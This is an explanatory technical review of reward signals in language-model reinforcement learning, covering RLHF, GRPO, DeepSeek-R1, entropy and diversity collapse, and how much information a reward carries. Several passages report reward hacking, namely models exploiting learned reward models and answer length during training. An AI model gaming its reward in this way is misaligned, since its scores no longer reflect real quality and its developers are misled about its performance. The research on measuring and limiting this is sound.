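# Dense and sparse reward signals in reinforcement learning for language models, and the risk of policy collapse

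## Sparse feedback, dense feedback and what collapse means

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring its actions and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from the web and imitate worked examples. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training, most of which is now reinforcement learning, rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

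A developer can score a model's complete answer once, which is sparse feedback, or score every reasoning step or word fragment, which is dense feedback. Models usually learn faster from dense feedback. But several training runs that used it produced models that repeated themselves, lost variety, forgot earlier skills or stopped working, and researchers tend to call all of these outcomes "collapse". It is hard to say how much density contributed to these failures, because denser feedback usually also comes from a different source. A program can check whether a final answer is right, but scoring the two-hundredth word of a proof generally requires another model's judgment, which can be wrong.

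### The update behind every method

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it and repeats. In *Lecture 3*, Lambert applies the terms of reinforcement learning to this process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. The policy is the model itself, which turns a state into probabilities for the next token. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the model during training. The reward is the answer's score, which comes either from a program that checks the answer or from a second model that predicts human ratings.

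A raw reward means little on its own. A score of 0.7 is good on a prompt where the model usually gets 0.2 and poor on one where it usually gets 0.9. Training therefore works with the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the average. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the update in the form that the common algorithms share:

∇J = E[ Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | text so far) ]

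J is the average reward that training tries to raise, and yₜ is the token at position t. The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the model's weights to make that token more likely at that position. Aₜ is the token's advantage, which multiplies that direction. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves its probability unchanged. The sum runs over the tokens in a rollout, and E is the average over many rollouts.

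Sparse and dense feedback differ in how they set Aₜ in this equation. Suppose the model writes a 400-token solution, makes an arithmetic slip at token 310 and gets the wrong answer. With one score per answer, every token receives the same advantage, say −0.5, including the 309 sound tokens before the slip. Sound steps also appear in correct answers, where they receive positive advantages, so the errors cancel over many rollouts. Dense feedback can give a negative advantage to token 310 alone, provided that the scorer can tell where the mistake is. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares sparse feedback to playing chess without a coach, where the player learns the result once per game but not which moves decided it.

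A sparse reward can still produce different advantages for different tokens. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much early training on human feedback, uses an additional network to predict the final reward from each position in the text, and derives a separate advantage for each token from those predictions. Methods without such a network, including GRPO (which scores each rollout against others for the same prompt), give every token in a rollout the same advantage. In both cases the outside information arrives once per answer, but PPO uses its predictions to spread that information over the tokens.

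Four training methods differ in who writes the text and how often a score arrives:

| Method | Who writes the text | How often a score arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A person or another model | Every token |
| Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards | The model in training | Once per answer |
| Reinforcement learning with process rewards | The model in training | Once per reasoning step |
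| On-policy distillation | The model in training | Every token |

Supervised fine-tuning fits the same equation if Aₜ equals 1 for every token of the example text, but the model practises only in situations that appear in that text. When it later makes an early mistake, it is in a situation its training never covered, and the errors compound. Training on the model's own text, called on-policy training, avoids this. On-policy distillation adds feedback on every token. A student model writes the answer, and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, scores each token. According to Lambert's account of current practice, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra were each made by using this method to merge several specialist teachers into one final model.

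### Forward and reverse KL

Distillation needs a measure of the gap between the teacher's next-token probabilities and the student's. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, and it gives different results depending on which model comes first. With T(j) for the teacher's probability of token j and S(j) for the student's:

forward KL = Σⱼ T(j) · ln( T(j) / S(j) )

reverse KL = Σⱼ S(j) · ln( S(j) / T(j) )

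Take a point in a proof where two continuations are equally good. The teacher gives each a probability of 0.5, while the student has nearly settled on one of them, at 0.98 against 0.02. In nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, the two measures come out as follows:

forward KL = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.98) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.02) ≈ −0.34 + 1.61 = 1.27

reverse KL = 0.98 · ln(0.98/0.5) + 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.5) ≈ 0.66 − 0.06 = 0.60

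As the student's probability for the second continuation falls to zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL rises only to ln 2, about 0.69. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so the second continuation keeps its weight of one half however rarely the student generates it. Reverse KL uses the student's own probability as the weight, so a continuation the student has dropped adds almost nothing to the sum.

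*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) derives that on-policy distillation with reverse KL amounts to setting a token's advantage to the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. In the example, the neglected token would earn a large positive advantage of 3.2, but the student samples it only once in fifty attempts. If its probability reaches zero, the student never samples it and so never receives the correction. Reverse KL heavily penalizes the opposite fault, which is producing tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. If the student has the even split and the teacher has the lopsided one, reverse KL is 1.27 and forward KL is 0.60. This is why reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering".

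A measure that tolerates a lost option does not necessarily cause the loss. Forward and reverse KL both reach zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly, and Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, show that they produce practically the same updates when the student is close to that match. The direction matters when the student starts far from the teacher or lacks the capacity to copy it. They tested this by distilling larger Qwen3 models (an open family from Alibaba) into a student with 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics problems. With every teacher they tried, forward KL left the student's choices more spread out and reverse KL left them more concentrated, regardless of whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. On-policy text by itself made the student's choices slightly less concentrated, but this effect was two to three times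 smaller than that of the KL direction.

Each curve comes from a single run, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. But both forms score every token, and they did not move the model in the same direction. This suggests that density alone does not narrow a model.

### What people call collapse

The term "collapse" refers to at least five different outcomes. A training run can show one without the others, and each needs its own measurement.

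Entropy collapse concerns the next-token probabilities. Their entropy, −Σ p · ln p over the vocabulary, is zero when one token has all the probability and high when many tokens share it. In the example above, the teacher's entropy is 0.69 nats, equivalent to two equally likely tokens, and the student's is 0.10 nats, equivalent to about 1.1. Engineers average entropy over all positions and log it during training, which adds almost no compute. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. It attributes the fall to a loop in which training reinforces the answers that scored well, the probabilities concentrate on them, the model explores less, and the next batch contains even fewer alternatives.

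*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the decline in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages. This is expected, because probabilities sum to one, so raising a rewarded token's probability lowers the total for its competitors. How much the decline matters is less settled. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation, Robert and Qader (2026) quote a fitted law from earlier work, R = −a·e^H + b, in which performance R rises only as entropy H falls, up to a ceiling at zero entropy. *Revisiting Entropy* found instead that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that the correlation between the two depends heavily on the task, so a falling entropy curve is only a reason to look closer.

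Diversity collapse is a loss of variety among whole solutions. It is measured by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with success rates of 50% on one problem and 2% on another has an average pass@1 of 26% and an average pass@256 of nearly 100%. If training moves those rates to 90% and zero, average pass@1 rises to 45%, but average pass@256 falls to 50%.

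Real training runs show the same crossing. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after outcome-reward training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. At 128 attempts, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine percentage points on the Minerva mathematics benchmark. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed a single model through training. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass over the data, its pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

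Pass@k also has weaknesses. With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach a correct number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to the hardest solvable problems in one benchmark. They found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 problems they checked for the original model. A drop in pass@k can also hide gains. Chen and colleagues found that some problems became solvable during training while a larger number stopped being solvable, so a lower pass@256 does not prove that the model learned nothing new.

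Entropy is easier to measure than pass@k but can't replace it, because a model can vary its wording a great deal while using the same method every time. Robert and Qader report an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model with extra information, raised pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but cut pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%. The self-distilled model had higher token entropy than one trained with GRPO, but lower diversity in what it could solve.

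Degenerate output is the most visible kind of collapse. The model keeps writing, often repeating itself, until it reaches the length limit. The natural measures are the share of answers that reach the limit and the share with severe repetition. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which these shares reached 99.4% and 38%. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4% over the same training, so someone watching only the benchmark score would have seen a modest improvement.

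Collapse can also mean a sharp fall in accuracy, in the worst case to near zero. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) report that accuracy on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, dropped abruptly after a long stretch of apparent progress. This happened with all five baseline training recipes, in both the Qwen and Phi model families, even though two of the recipes included a penalty meant to restrain the policy. All five used outcome rewards from an automatic checker, so a run can fail this way without dense feedback.

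Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to an earlier loss of distinct strategies, meaning groups of solutions that training updates raise and lower together. They prove, under conditions on step size and answer length, that the common outcome-reward objectives tend to concentrate probability on a single strategy, and that useful accuracy across varied problems requires more than a minimum number of strategies. The result holds only with high probability, and they expect some runs to escape. They also propose a warning index, computed from the gradient of each rollout's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores. The index is the squared length of the sum of these gradients across a group of rollouts, divided by the sum of their squared lengths. It is about 1 for unrelated rollouts and equals the number of rollouts in the group when they are identical. In their experiments,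 the index crossed an alarm threshold of 1.013 before accuracy fell.

The remaining kind, loss of earlier skills, does not appear in measurements of the task being trained, so researchers have to retest what the model could do before. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, it used one test for the new knowledge and another, IF-eval, for instruction following. Learning the documents made the model worse at following instructions. That damage came from supervised training on text the model had not written, without any reinforcement learning.

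### "Model collapse" is something else

The best-known use of "collapse" refers to a different process, in which each generation of a model learns from text that the previous generation produced. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied this process in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The model first loses the rare parts of the original data, then converges on a distribution that barely resembles the original and often has far less variation.

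The main cause is finite sampling. If a phrase has a probability of one in a thousand and the next generation learns from a thousand samples, there is about a 37% chance that the phrase never appears among them. A successor that copies its training data perfectly will then give the phrase a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. Shumailov and colleagues prove, for a simple discrete case, that only one output survives after enough generations. This happens even if nothing scores the outputs. The proof assumes that each generation sees only its predecessor's output. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in an experiment with a small language model, the degradation was minor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, some of them conflicting. They also objected that many prominent results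 depend on deleting the real data after every round, which they consider unrealistic.

The first symptom, the disappearance of rare outputs, looks much like diversity collapse in reinforcement learning, and sampling contributes to both. A correct solution with a one-in-a-thousand chance will be absent from a group of eight rollouts more than 99% of the time, so it usually gets no reinforcement while the common solutions do. But in reinforcement learning, the advantage also moves probability toward the sampled answers that scored well, within a single training run. Unlimited sampling would remove the main error that Shumailov and colleagues describe, but not the pressure from the reward, because, as Robert and Qader point out, the objective rewards success but not preserving alternatives.

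## One reward per answer: RLHF and DeepSeek-R1

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which led to chat assistants, gives a model one score per finished answer. People compare answers before this training begins, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model then scores the answers during training.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of many prompts. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from every pair in those rankings by minimizing

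loss = −ln σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) )

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. A 2-point gap corresponds to an 88% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. In the last stage, the language model wrote one answer to a customer's prompt, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended.

That score was the sparse part of the signal. Ouyang and colleagues also charged the model at every token for moving away from its starting point, the model that had learned from the contractors' examples:

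penalty at token t = β · ln( π(yₜ) / π_start(yₜ) )

With β at 0.02, a token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.6 receives a penalty of 0.02 · ln 3, or about 0.02 points. These small penalties add up over hundreds of tokens. A token that has become less likely receives a small bonus instead. Apart from the factor β, this is the per-token signal of on-policy distillation with reverse KL, with the starting model as the teacher. RLHF therefore always combined a sparse reward for quality with a dense pull toward an earlier version of the model.

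The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Training lowered scores on some reading and translation benchmarks, but Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced the drop by mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text.

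### Over-optimizing a learned reward

Reward models predict human preferences imperfectly. The ones Ouyang and colleagues tested matched the choices of the contractors whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other contractors 69.6% of the time. Some of the misses reflect disagreement among the contractors, who agreed with each other in only 73% of cases. The rest are errors, and reinforcement learning tends to steer the language model toward answers that the reward model overrates.

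Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much damage this does. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they trained a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold reward peaked and then fell.

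They fitted the gold reward R with a simple curve, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point:

R = d · (α − γ · ln d)

The constant α sets how fast the gold reward grows early on, and γ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/γ − 1). If training continues to about 2.7 times that distance, the whole gain is lost. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold reward training could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance.

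The per-token penalty did not fix the problem. In these experiments, the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the strength of the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. It is plausible, though, because the penalty measures distance from the starting model and contains no information about where the reward model is wrong.

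Later work has mostly confirmed and extended the 2022 result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward and found that the same curve fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. These methods often exploit answer length, but correcting for it did not remove the decline in gold reward.

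Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, which caps how far the model can move from its starting point, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K). The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so a developer should raise K only in step with ln M. When data is the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 22%. Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They optimized by picking the best of several answers or by reweighting the model's probabilities, so the fit is weaker evidence about a long reinforcement learning run, where the model keeps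 changing.

### GRPO and DeepSeek-R1

If errors in the reward limit how long training can usefully run, a developer can look for a more accurate one. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for its reasoning models, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with a reference and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it ran the submission against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that marked the reasoning separately from the result. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

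The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO starts by sampling a group of answers to the same question and scoring each one. It then turns each score into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 · 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's number. Other results for a group of eight work out as follows:

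| Correct answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

When all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, as in the formula in *AgentMath* (2025), so the result is zero instead of an undefined 0/0. Such a group contributes nothing to the reward's gradient. The model learns only from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and the computation spent answering the others is wasted.

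Dividing by the standard deviation also gives a rare correct answer a large advantage, +2.65 if it is the only one in a group of eight. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the same answer would get +0.875. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the group's standard deviation as the quantity that connects these variants. For right-or-wrong rewards, the average size of GRPO's advantages in a group is twice the standard deviation, so the signal fades as a question becomes very easy or very hard.

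GRPO also limits how much one batch can change the model. It tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer, and it maximizes

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function holds ρ between the two bounds. A token stops contributing once its probability has risen by the fraction ε if its advantage is positive, or fallen by that fraction if its advantage is negative. GRPO puts the KL penalty in a separate term of the objective, whereas RLHF with PPO subtracts it from the reward. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek made this change because it wanted the model to be free to write long solutions, and a penalty that accumulates over tokens can also penalize length.

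DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, without example solutions. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Over the run, the model's solutions grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. These habits spread because answers that contained them were more often correct, although the habits themselves were not directly rewarded.

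The reward also did not constrain language or readability. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within one solution, and its reasoning was hard to read. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained on a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for the share of words in the right language. It later ran a second round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, with reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used those reward models in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training against them led to reward hacking. Gao and colleagues had measured the same decline before it appeared in this production run.

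DeepSeek also compared GRPO with PPO, which uses a reward-predicting network. With the parameter λ at 0.95, a common default, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on a mathematics benchmark. It nearly caught up when DeepSeek raised λ to 1, which makes the advantages depend less on the network's intermediate predictions. These predictions are difficult for long solutions because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. Both PPO settings used the same sparse reward, but relying more on an unreliable predictor to spread it over tokens hurt learning in this case. The comparison used one fairly small model.

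### Why the reward narrows the model

A more reliable reward does not stop a model from narrowing. DeepSeek saw a sign of this before R1, when reinforcement learning improved the *DeepSeekMath* model's majority-vote accuracy but not its pass@k. Training had made correct answers more frequent on problems the model could already solve.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, described the same process through entropy. Theirs is the fitted law mentioned earlier:

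R = −a · e^H + b

R is accuracy on held-out problems, and a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. The quantity e^H is roughly the number of tokens the model chooses among at each position, and accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a when that number falls to one. If the law holds, a developer can estimate early in a run where accuracy will level off.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* draws its data from eleven open models in four families, trained with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the run, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual performance gain. The rest of the run added only the remaining 24%. These results fit the law well. Under it, a model that starts at 0.3 nats of entropy and ends near zero should make 76% of its gain by the time it has lost 73% of its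 entropy.

The narrowing depends on how likely the rewarded tokens already were. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) derives a probability threshold of e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. Rewarding a token above the threshold lowers entropy, and rewarding one below it raises entropy. For the student in the earlier example, which gives one continuation 0.98 and another 0.02, the threshold is about 0.91, so rewarding the common continuation narrows the model further and rewarding the rare one broadens it. But the model samples the common continuation 49 times as often, so if both lead to correct answers, nearly all the positive updates narrow the model.

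Cui and colleagues express this as a covariance. Entropy falls when tokens that already have high probability also have high advantages. They found that this covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which explains why entropy kept falling. The argument doesn't depend on how often a score arrives, so a dense signal that favoured the model's likely tokens would have the same effect.

It is less clear how strictly the law holds. Accuracy and entropy both change steadily during training, so a close fit between them does not show that the gain in accuracy required the loss of entropy. As the previous section noted, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found runs in which performance improved without such a loss. It also found that models with more severe entropy collapse were worse calibrated, which is a drawback even when accuracy holds up, because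 their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right.

### Remedies, from DAPO to covariance

The best-known remedy changes the clipping rule. Under a symmetric limit of ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 is no longer reinforced once its probability reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 cannot reach the upper limit, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. The symmetric limit therefore restricts the reinforcement of rare tokens, which would raise entropy, but not of common ones.

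DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, raises the upper bound. With an upper ε of 0.28, the rare token can reach 0.0128 in one batch. If it hit the bound in every batch, it would climb from 1% to 50% in 16 batches instead of 22. DAPO leaves the lower bound unchanged because loosening it would let training push unlikely tokens to zero faster. It also drops the KL penalty and addresses the wasted computation by replacing groups whose answers are all right or all wrong with new ones. *AgentMath* followed DAPO in raising the upper bound and dropping the KL penalty for a model that uses tools to solve mathematics problems.

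For R1, DeepSeek had used a much higher limit, setting ε to 10 in the first stage of reinforcement learning, so a token's probability could grow elevenfold before clipping applied. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that a low limit cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable.

Cui and colleagues pick out the small share of tokens that contribute most to the covariance, then either block the update for some of them or apply a KL penalty to them alone. According to the method's *Recipe* page from verl, an open-source training library, the two versions beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model gained about 15% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

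Those gains call for some caution. An AIME benchmark has only thirty questions, and Robert and Qader report that scores from two runs of the same model with different random seeds can differ by up to fifteen points. They also warn that even random rewards can raise the scores of Qwen models, which include the 32-billion-parameter model. The average gain across several benchmarks is smaller than the AIME gain, but it is better evidence.

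It is also unclear how well such results carry over to the largest runs. In Lambert's figures from December 2026, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. For Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many as pretraining. Lambert describes reinforcement learning at that scale as mostly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput. One of the main difficulties he covers is that the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. This mismatch can cause a large run to fail, and a clipping rule that preserves entropy in a 32-billion-parameter model does not address it.

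### Does RLVR find new solutions?

Yue and colleagues raised a sharper objection. In their pass@k results, the original models overtook the trained ones once each had enough attempts, which suggested that RLVR only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily.

They checked several possible explanations. The choice of algorithm made little difference. They trained models with six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and on new problems from the same source, each model's pass@1 was between 42.6 and 43.9 points below the original model's pass@256. Sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 helped slightly, but the original model still scored higher at high k. A separate 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model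 but also lost that lead as the number of attempts increased.

Low entropy was only part of the cause. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which spreads out its next-token probabilities, until its entropy matched the original model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's. Adding a KL penalty toward the starting model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising because the penalty is supposed to keep the model close to its starting point, though they tried only one penalty strength.

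Two further observations support their reading. On the 2024 AIME, the original model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could solve. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests it could have produced them itself, but this test covered only two problems.

Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its base model at every k tested. This training was dense, since it supplied a target for every token, and it widened the range of problems the model could solve. That is probably because the solutions came from a much stronger model and contained methods the student would rarely have sampled. The comparison does not isolate the effect of density, because the distilled model also learned from far more material than the models trained with outcome rewards.

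By contrast, in Nvidia's ProRL experiments, also from 2025, RLVR produced a model that solved some problems on which its starting model had failed at every attempt. ProRL used longer training, more varied tasks, a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. The KL penalty alone probably does not explain the result, given what Yue and colleagues found about it. Longer training on varied tasks seems a better explanation, but ProRL changed several things at once.

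The two findings are compatible. A model can learn to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve a larger number, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues observed within a single run, and the balance may depend on how many kinds of problems it trains on. Yue and colleagues' comparison of algorithms used only 2,000 training problems, and they left open whether models trained in much larger runs would overtake the original. Their work is strong evidence that RLVR as practised in early 2025 narrowed the range of problems models could solve, but weak evidence about what outcome rewards can achieve in principle, especially now that developers spend more computation on reinforcement learning than on pretraining.

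### Why outcome rewards stayed the default

Developers kept using outcome rewards despite the narrowing. In August 2026, Robert and Qader called RLVR the dominant way to give language models reasoning ability. One reason is that a learned judge is much easier to fool than a program that compares two numbers. DeepSeek used no learned reward models in its reasoning training, for whole answers or individual steps, because its models had learned to exploit them in large runs.

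A checker can still be wrong. It gives full marks to a correct number that came from faulty reasoning, and a weak set of tests will pass a broken program. To strengthen its tests, DeepSeek had a model write programs that generated candidate test cases, as *DeepSeek-R1* describes. The company discarded the cases that known correct solutions failed, then selected those that caught known wrong solutions. Mistakes in such a checker are easier to find and fix than mistakes in a reward model, because an engineer can read the test that let a bad answer through.

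Checking answers also requires no second large model, no human labels for each step and no retraining when the policy changes. Running code takes time, but DeepSeek ran its checks in parallel with other parts of the system. Generating the answers takes most of the compute, and every on-policy method has to do that.

These advantages hold only where a checker exists. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training data because it could not easily determine whether they were correct. For writing and other open-ended tasks, it created examples through human annotation and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

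## How much one reward can teach: the dispute over information per episode

A checkable outcome reward is reliable, but it gives a model very little information. Several researchers have measured this information in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. They conclude that training on outcome rewards is extremely inefficient, which would give dense feedback a large built-in advantage. The limit they derive follows from simple mathematics, but there is a dispute over whether it restricts what models learn in practice.

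### The limit on a pass/fail result

If a model passes a task with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01, a pass is surprising and carries 6.6 bits, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts. The other 99 results are failures that anyone would have predicted, worth about 0.014 bits each, so the average is 0.08 bits. It is the same at p = 0.99, where the failures are the rare event. The length of the answer does not appear in the formula.

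Showing the model a correct answer to which it gave probability p would supply log₂(1/p) bits, which grows as the model gets worse:

| Pass rate | Average bits from pass/fail | Bits from seeing the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Pass/fail feedback looks much worse on a logarithmic scale of pass rates than on a linear one. It supplies at least 0.47 bits per episode at pass rates between 0.1 and 0.9, which is most of the linear scale. But a model that starts by guessing among 100,000 tokens must improve tenfold four times to reach 0.1. If each tenfold improvement takes about the same compute, the model spends most of its training at the low pass rates in the upper rows of the table. In the top row, it needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

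The equal-compute assumption is weak, because the known scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, not how its pass rate grows. Developers also avoid the upper rows by starting reinforcement learning only after pretraining has made success reasonably common. The calculation therefore explains well why the method needs a capable starting model, but it poorly predicts how much the method can then improve that model. Low pass rates still waste samples. With a pass rate of 0.01 and groups of 16 answers, 85% of groups contain no correct answer, and GRPO learns nothing from them.

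Pass/fail feedback can never supply more information on average than the right answer, even at pass rates above 0.5, because anyone who knows the right answer can also grade the guess. At a pass rate of 0.9, H(p) is 0.47 bits and log₂(1/p) is only 0.15, but these aren't comparable, since H(p) averages over all results and log₂(1/p) describes a single case. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, telling it the right one supplies 1.5 bits on average, while grading one sampled guess supplies 0.91.

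### From bits per answer to bits per token

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* derives the limit from the update rule itself. Each update is a direction, ∇ log π, multiplied by an advantage. The direction depends only on the text the model wrote, so the training software could compute it before anyone graded the answer. Only the advantage depends on the reward, which gives

information about the reward in one update ≤ H(advantage)

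If the advantage can take B distinguishable values, an episode supplies at most log₂ B bits. The update changes billions of weights, but the advantage is a single number that sets only the size and sign of the step along a direction that was already fixed. An outcome reward thus supplies O(1) bits per episode, meaning that the amount does not grow with the length of the answer. Thinking Machines estimates that on-policy distillation supplies O(N) bits, which grows in proportion to the number of tokens N.

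*sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that works through these bounds, shows that marking each token of a T-token answer right or wrong can provide the full T bits if the target is a string of random binary digits, because each mark then reveals one digit. Ordinary text is far more predictable. A teacher and a student usually agree about how a word ends, so the teacher's score there adds almost no information. A dense signal therefore probably carries much less information than its length suggests.

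Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), divides the bits in a reward by the number of tokens in the episode, because each token takes compute. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a model late in pretraining already predicts much of the next token, and Ord estimates that it can gain about 3 bits from each one. Outcome rewards on reasoning answers of more than 10,000 tokens supply less than 0.0001 bits per token. On the longest agent tasks, which Ord guesses take a million output tokens per attempt, they supply less than one bit per million tokens.

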